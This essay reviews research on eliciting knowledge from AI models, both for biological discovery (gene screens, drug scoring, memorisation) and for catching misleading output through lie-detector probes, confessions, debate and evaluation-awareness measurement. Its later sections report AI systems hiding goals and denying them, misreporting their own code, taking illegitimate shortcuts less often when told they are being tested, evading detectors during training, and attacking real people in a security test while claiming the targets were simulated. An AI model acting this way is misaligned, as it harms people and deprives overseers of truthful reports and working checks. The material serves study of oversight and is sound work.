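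Early in 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reported on a model trained on fragments of DNA that circulate in blood. The model could help to detect Alzheimer's disease, and Goodfire's analysis suggested that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. This result is useful because researchers can check it by measuring fragment lengths in new patients, without using the model. The check is essential because the way a laboratory stores and prepares blood can also change fragment lengths, so the model might have learned a difference between groups of samples rather than a sign of the disease.

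AssayFormer learned from experimental results and the model Goodfire studied learned from DNA, so neither case involves asking a language model what it knows. The findings could be new to science because the data contained patterns that no one had written down. Reading a language model's activations might connect scattered facts, as Swanson did, but the model has mostly learned about nature from what people have written.

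### Discovery or rediscovery?

A model tested on old experiments may remember their results. In *AssayBench*, De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by asking models to list the 100 genes most likely to be hits in each of several hundred screens. They compared scores on screens published after 2021 with scores on 19 newer ones published after September 2025. The language models' scores fell more on the newest screens than did those of a small predictor trained only on earlier results, as one would expect if the language models had read about some of the older screens.

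The comparison is imperfect, however. The newest screens may have been harder for language models, because 17 of the 19 measured molecular signals within cells, compared with 12% of the larger set. The small predictor's score also had much less room to fall, since it started at about a third of Gemini 3 Pro's.

Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge may also be less specific than its results suggest. About 22.3% of the genes it listed were hits. A list of the genes that had most often been hits in past screens of the same general type did almost as well, at 22.0%, though Gemini ranked the strongest hits somewhat better. A laboratory that wants to know what a model adds should compare it with such a list as well as with random choice.

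Drug studies have a similar problem. In *HypoEvolve*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored proposed cancer drugs using data on which genes cancer cells need to survive. A program that always answered "thalidomide" would have come first, or tied for first, in 30 of 31 cancer types, because nearly every kind of cell needs one of the drug's listed targets. The researchers therefore subtracted each target's typical importance across all cancers. Thalidomide's score for acute myeloid leukaemia fell from 1.000 to 0.004, while imatinib kept a score of 0.967 for chronic myeloid leukaemia.

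The corrected score is much better, but a model can still get an almost perfect score by suggesting a treatment that researchers already know. Imatinib, for example, has been a standard treatment for chronic myeloid leukaemia for over two decades.

*SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) found that models also answered questions about well-studied genes much more accurately than questions about neglected ones. Neglected genes appear in fewer papers and often have uninformative names made of letters and numbers. If a model's picks favor well-studied genes as a result, a laboratory that relies on them will publish more about those genes, and the next model will learn even more about them.

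Supplying evidence can reduce this bias. *AROMA* (2026) predicts the effects of disrupting genes by combining a language model with retrieved facts and other biological data. It performed worse on rarely mentioned genes than on frequently mentioned ones, but the gap was much smaller than for a version without those additions. So a search tool or a measurement would probably help more with a neglected gene than a better question would.

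Testing models on findings published after their training avoids simple memorisation. *BIODISCO* (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025) limited its system to older models and papers and asked it for hypotheses on topics from later publications. The system's hypotheses had a median textual similarity of 0.68 to the published ones, while unrelated published hypotheses scored 0.34 against each other. This is a weak test, since two hypotheses about the same gene will resemble each other even if one is false. In a stricter test, the researchers named two items, such as a chemical and a gene, and the system stated whether their relationship was positive or negative. It was right 82 to 90% of the time, but it didn't have to discover that the two were related.

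In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) gave models no search tools and asked them to solve problems from AI research papers published after the models were trained. Another model judged more than 70% of the solutions successful, although fewer than 19% matched the published approach. In a separate blind test with 20 researchers, the models' solutions won 73.5% of the decided comparisons on whether they would solve the problem. The models were clearly doing more than repeating the published answers. But nobody ran the proposed methods, and HypoKG showed that a proposal can easily get high marks just by being plausible.

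### How much would better elicitation add?

Almost all of these studies used ordinary prompts, and the candidates a model gives in response may not reflect all of its knowledge. De Brouwer and colleagues come closest to measuring how much knowledge such prompts miss. Their main score runs from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

| Model and method | Ordinary prompt | With the method |
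| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with ten similar past screens in the prompt | 0.157 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with an automatically optimised prompt | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with training on past screens | 0.121 | 0.129 |

Combining lists from several models scored 0.163, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro alone. None of these gains is large, though much higher scores were possible. A method that used hindsight to choose the most similar past screen scored 0.292. The models may not have the information needed to do better on gene screens, or these methods may be the wrong ones to elicit it.

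Liu and colleagues got a much bigger improvement in drug selection. They had GPT-5.4 mini write several hypotheses for each cancer, compare them in pairs, and revise and combine the best ones over three rounds. The average score for the chosen drug was 0.171, compared with 0.039 when the model wrote a single hypothesis and 0.115 for the best competing method. All the methods used the same model and could search the literature in the same way, so the extra comparison and revision produced the improvement, though they also required more computation. Because the score rewards standard treatments, some of the gain may have come from choosing the best-known drug more reliably.

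Models can often recognise a correct answer that they never produce, and a gene screen comes with a complete list of possible answers. A laboratory could therefore ask a model to judge every gene separately, using several wordings and letting it reason before it answers, and then test the genes with the highest scores. Even 18,000 judgements could cost little compared with hundreds of experiments. None of these studies tried this approach, although it is the one that the earlier results on recall most strongly suggest. With an open model, the laboratory could also train a probe on results from past screens and use it to rank the same genes.

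To measure the benefit, researchers would give each method the same number of tests in a new screen and fix the lists of genes before anyone saw a result. The methods should include an ordinary prompt, the improved elicitation, a table of frequent past hits, and random choice. Researchers would probably need several screens, preferably including some, like Sanchez, where models have shown no advantage so far. In a single screen, if better elicitation raised the yield from 59 to 77 hits in 640 tests, a gain of 30%, the difference would be only about 1.6 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce.

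## Would better elicitation leave a model less room to mislead people?

A model's wrong suggestion in a gene screen wastes one test, and that test exposes the error. People who rely on a model for information usually have no such check. A doctor who asks for a summary of a drug trial to avoid reading the full report might not notice that the summary is misleading until it has harmed patients.

In an invented trial, 200 patients took a drug and 200 took a placebo. The trial mainly tested whether the drug kept people out of hospital. It made no clear difference, since 30 patients on the drug and 32 on the placebo were admitted. Pain improved slightly with the drug, but eleven other secondary measures didn't. Fourteen patients on the drug and two on the placebo showed signs of liver damage. A model reads the trial report and tells a doctor that the drug halved hospital admissions.

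An overseer could give the same report to the same model in a new conversation and ask how many patients in each group were hospitalised. If the answer is 30 and 32, the summary contradicts the model's own reading of the trial, and the overseer can reject it without having studied the trial. A probe might also flag the sentence while the model is writing it. If overseers ran such checks often and acted on them, a model that weighs consequences would gain little from false statements, and training could penalise the ones the checks exposed.

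Checking a model's summary of a trial against the model's own view works only if the model understood the trial, the check reveals that view, and the summary contains a statement to compare with it. Somebody must also be able to act on the result. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) accept that a lie detector wouldn't fix a model's goals, but value it because it "raises the cost of hiding".

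A careful reader could also catch the false claim about admissions by checking the trial report. Elicitation helps most when no document can settle whether a claim is true. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) questioned two versions of Qwen3.6-27B about a hidden goal that only one of them had. Both denied having it, in transcripts with the same structure. A probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, while someone who saw only the transcripts would have had to guess.

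### Five ways to mislead

A summary can mislead the doctor without containing a false sentence.

| Way to mislead | In the summary | What elicitation can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False statement | "The drug halved hospital admissions" | Obtain figures that contradict it |
| Omission | Nothing about liver damage | Reveal the damage if someone asks about side effects |
| Selection of true facts | Only the improvement in pain | Reveal the other results if someone asks for them |
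| False confidence | "The drug clearly reduces pain" | Show that the model is much less sure |
| False report of its own actions | "I checked the figures against the patient records" | Prompt an admission, though a log is better evidence |

Lie detectors are built to catch statements that a model believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately limited theirs to such statements, excluding true statements that mislead. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) tested this excluded kind of deception. Some of the three open models it studied reliably misled people without saying anything false, especially when the prompt included examples of how to do it. Probes trained on true and false statements were significantly worse at catching this than at catching lies.

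*AgentDecept* (2026) found a similar drop in tool-using models. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, a probe for falsification caught 56.8% of cases, while a combined detector that also had to find concealment and equivocation caught 35.9%. The probes used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts that Gemini had produced, so they measured how GLM represented Gemini's behaviour and could not detect what Gemini believed.

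An overseer can find some omissions by asking a broader question, such as what the summary leaves out that a prescribing doctor would want to know. To catch a selective summary, the overseer could ask the model what a typical reader of the summary would conclude about the drug, then ask separately what the model concludes from the full report. A large difference would suggest that the summary misleads, even if every sentence in it is true. *Probing the Limits* similarly recommends looking for models' representations of what other people believe. But somebody has to think of these questions, so asking them is much less automatic than running a probe over every sentence.

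False confidence is easier to check, because repeated sampling and stated probabilities already give rough measures of how sure a model is. If the model uses "clearly" when it makes the claim about pain, but gives that claim a probability of 60% in a separate conversation, "clearly" is misleading. This comparison is less reliable when the model is poorly calibrated.

To find out what a model did, investigators should check the record of its actions before relying on elicitation. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 described its programs as using slightly different numbers from those in the code. The differences affected what the programs did, and anyone with the code could see them. Logs are less useful for finding out a model's reasons. Hopkins and colleagues got models to choose wrong answers by marking those answers with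 a star, and the models then justified their choices without mentioning the star. The computation that produces the explanation may have no information about the star's influence, in which case elicitation cannot recover an accurate one.

### When lies are rare

Because most answers are honest, even a detector of outright false statements can raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are lies. The probe for Llama 3.3 70B that Casademunt and colleagues reproduced detected 86.7% of deceptive replies in role-play at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies. At those rates, it would flag about 87 lies and 99 of the 9,900 honest answers, so fewer than half of the 186 flagged answers would be lies.

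More generally, let r be the share of answers that are lies, d the share of lies that the detector catches and f the share of honest answers that it flags. The share of flagged answers that are lies is then

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

The table applies this formula with f fixed at 1%.

| Lies in 10,000 answers | Share of lies caught | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are lies |
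| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 86.7% | 867 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 87 | 99 | 47% |
| 100 | 73.2% | 73 | 99 | 43% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) reported that a probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after fixing it.

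A detector like this is still very useful for deciding what to read, because the overseer can find most of the lies by reading 186 answers instead of 10,000. But the detector would be a poor basis for punishing a model or automatically withdrawing it. The 13 lies it misses could also be the ones that matter most.

A stricter threshold doesn't always make a probe's flags more trustworthy. When *AgentDecept* halved its false-alarm rate from 2% to 1%, the share of falsifications caught fell from 56.8% to 18.9%, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.979. With 100 lies in 10,000 answers, the looser threshold would flag 57 lies and 198 honest answers, so 22% of its flags would be lies. The stricter one would flag 19 lies and 99 honest answers, so only 16% would be lies. This is only a rough illustration, because the study counted false alarms per turn and catches per transcript.

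Cooney distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one of several auditing tools, which requires only a moderate signal. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance it doesn't believe it has a particular goal. In June 2026, Cooney judged the strong hope to be well out of reach. On models trained to hold hidden beliefs, detectors that didn't read the models' reasoning had a median balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance.

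Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on seven of those models and one of their own. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. But the test kept only lies that were also visible in the model's reasoning, which may have removed the harder cases. The model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for each, so reading the activations added little on these models.

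### Would honesty be enough?

Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search, said he would be fairly optimistic about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) if researchers could make models robustly honest, including models that know far more than any person. Such a model could tell its overseers about consequences of a plan that they couldn't work out for themselves. Even if the method for getting honest answers were too fragile to use in training, people could consult the model while they developed sturdier methods.

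Burns expected that a search for consistent features could find what a model believes, because keeping track of what is true helps a model predict text. If a passage has been accurate so far, it will probably continue to be. The search might instead find a feature for what people would say, which a model trained on human writing should also represent. Burns thought there would be only a few such candidates and proposed telling them apart with questions that no human can answer. On those questions, the feature for human opinion should be near 50%, while the model's own belief should be close to 0% or 100%.

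One critic replied that there could be far too many candidates. If a model stored 20 unrelated facts in separate dimensions, a direction could assign "true" to either side of each fact and still be consistent. That allows 2²⁰ directions, or more than a million, only one of which matches the truth. Real models are unlikely to store facts this way, but they may well group them by, for instance, which political party accepts them. This is a serious worry because, as described earlier, unsupervised methods have sorted political statements by their leaning. Burns's test with unanswerable questions also assumes that people are unsure when they don't know, but people are often confident and wrong.

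A very capable model might also have knowledge that it never connects with language, just as a program that masters a board game by playing it has no sentences about its strategy. Asking whether a statement is true would then miss much of the model's knowledge. Burns thought training or prompting could probably fix this. He also set aside models that actively disguise their internal representations, though overseers would fear these most. The impossibility theorem described earlier means that rewarding good answers can't guarantee an honest model without further assumptions about how training works.

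Even perfect access to a model's beliefs might not prevent harm, because a model can hold a correct belief and act against it. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Overseers could have obtained the right answer with a plain question, but it would have helped prevent harm only if they had asked before the attack and been able to stop it.

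A model may also have different beliefs in different roles. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. Their probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model's "free" persona may believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, an auditor who questioned only that persona would get an honest answer and miss the hidden goal.

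### People who believed the model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models better at misleading people. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether answers were correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long passage and by 18 on programming problems.

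Nobody had trained these models to deceive. Probes that can detect deliberately planted deception didn't work on these models' errors, perhaps because the models didn't represent the wrong answers as false. If so, comparing an answer with the model's belief wouldn't have helped either, and the people would have needed independent evidence.

Training models to persuade can also make them less accurate. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models, and reported the results in *Science* in December 2025. Training the models to persuade increased their effect on people's views by as much as 51%, and changing the prompt increased it by as much as 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make their claims less accurate. The errors may not be what persuaded people, because the more persuasive models also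 included more factual claims in their arguments.

Hearing an opposing argument can help people recognize when a convincing one is wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they couldn't read. Two models that could read it argued for different answers and quoted from the text. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

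Debate also partly addresses the problem of omissions. A second model assigned to argue against prescribing the drug could strengthen its case by mentioning the 14 patients with liver damage, so the doctor wouldn't have to know what to ask. But this depends on the second model exposing the first, which is doubtful if both are copies that mislead in the same way.

### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

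Ordinary training encourages a model to hide its mistakes, because an answer that admits to a shortcut usually scores lower than one that conceals it. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove this incentive in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025. They had a version of GPT-5 answer and then write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for its honesty, and nothing the model confessed could lower its reward for the answer.

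Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. If it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, that share would be about one in five. Training made the reports only modestly more honest, since the model often confessed without it.

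A confession about the drug summary could reveal that the model never opened the patient records. If the instructions had asked for side effects, it might also reveal the missing liver results. A confession can't correct a misreading of the trial that the model hasn't detected.

Training a model to admit one kind of lie may not teach it to admit others. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families, in 12 settings that included flattery, pretended inability and false claims under pressure. They trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had just lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training. The labels may be part of the reason, because about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the candidate examples.

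A more capable model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with no extra training. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. Casademunt and colleagues' honesty fine-tuning, which included confessions, did carry over to censored subjects, perhaps because those models already had the facts and needed only a change in behavior.

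A model that admits to deception doesn't always behave better. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) showed a Qwen model its own deceptive answers, and the model usually recognised them as deceptive. It did so just as well after fine-tuning made it more inclined to deceive. When asked which of two answers it would give, the original model chose the deceptive one 5% of the time in one comparison, and the fine-tuned version chose it 45% of the time. An overseer would learn something important from the model's stated choice, but the model would still need fixing.

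### Lie detectors in training

Developers could also use a lie detector to decide which answers to reward, but this can teach a model to evade the detector instead of being honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) tested this approach with detectors of varying quality. With reinforcement learning, where the model tries out its own answers, models trained with a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies deceived on the great majority of questions. With a method that learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers, weaker detectors increased lying much less.

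Catch rates measured on instructed lies may also be far too optimistic. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a detector on lies that Llama models were prompted to tell and on lies they told without being asked. The detector distinguished the requested lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. The missed lies were subtle, so the researchers don't conclude that the detector is broken, but for a doctor reading a summary, a subtle falsehood is more dangerous than an obvious one.

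These figures also weaken the claim that detection makes lying risky. If a detector had an independent 86.7% chance of catching each lie, a model that told five lies would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance (0.133⁵) of escaping detection every time. At a catch rate of 9%, that chance would be 62%, and at 2%, it would be 90%. Assuming independence also favors the detector, since a kind of lie that escapes once will probably escape again.

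### Measuring honesty in 2026 models

Most tests of honesty compare what a model says under pressure with what it says in neutral conditions, as the MASK benchmark did in 2025. Others check what the model says against a known fact. For example, UK AISI released RealityTest in June 2026 to check, in five languages, whether systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. Developers also run automated audits, in which other models put the tested model into difficult situations and judge how it behaves.

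All these tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and that assumption is getting weaker. peralice put Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an illegitimate shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and real tests rarely include such a plain statement that the model is being tested.

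Models may suspect they are being tested without being told. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it suspects nothing and 7% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, evaluators will measure a cheating rate of 0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34, or about 8%. If it suspects nothing in ordinary use, its rate there will be 34%, about four times as high. If it is equally suspicious in ordinary use, its rate there will also be about 8%, so evaluators need to know how often it suspects a test in both settings.

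Anthropic tries to measure directly whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. cheema (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested appears to have affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audit's results slightly or discard them.

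Elicitation could help evaluators improve honesty tests. If a model's activations show when it treats a scenario as a likely test, evaluators can compare its honesty in transcripts with and without this sign, and rewrite the scenarios that look artificial. They would still need to interpret the comparison carefully, because the scenarios it treats as likely tests may also be the ones that give it the strongest incentive to mislead.

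Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. In a review for the evaluation group METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misaligned behaviour was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

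In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let overseers catch a system doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated, because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way about real people. A model that misreports a drug trial during a test has therefore given its evaluators good reason to distrust its summaries, even if it suspected the test. An accurate summary from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence that it will give the next doctor an accurate one.
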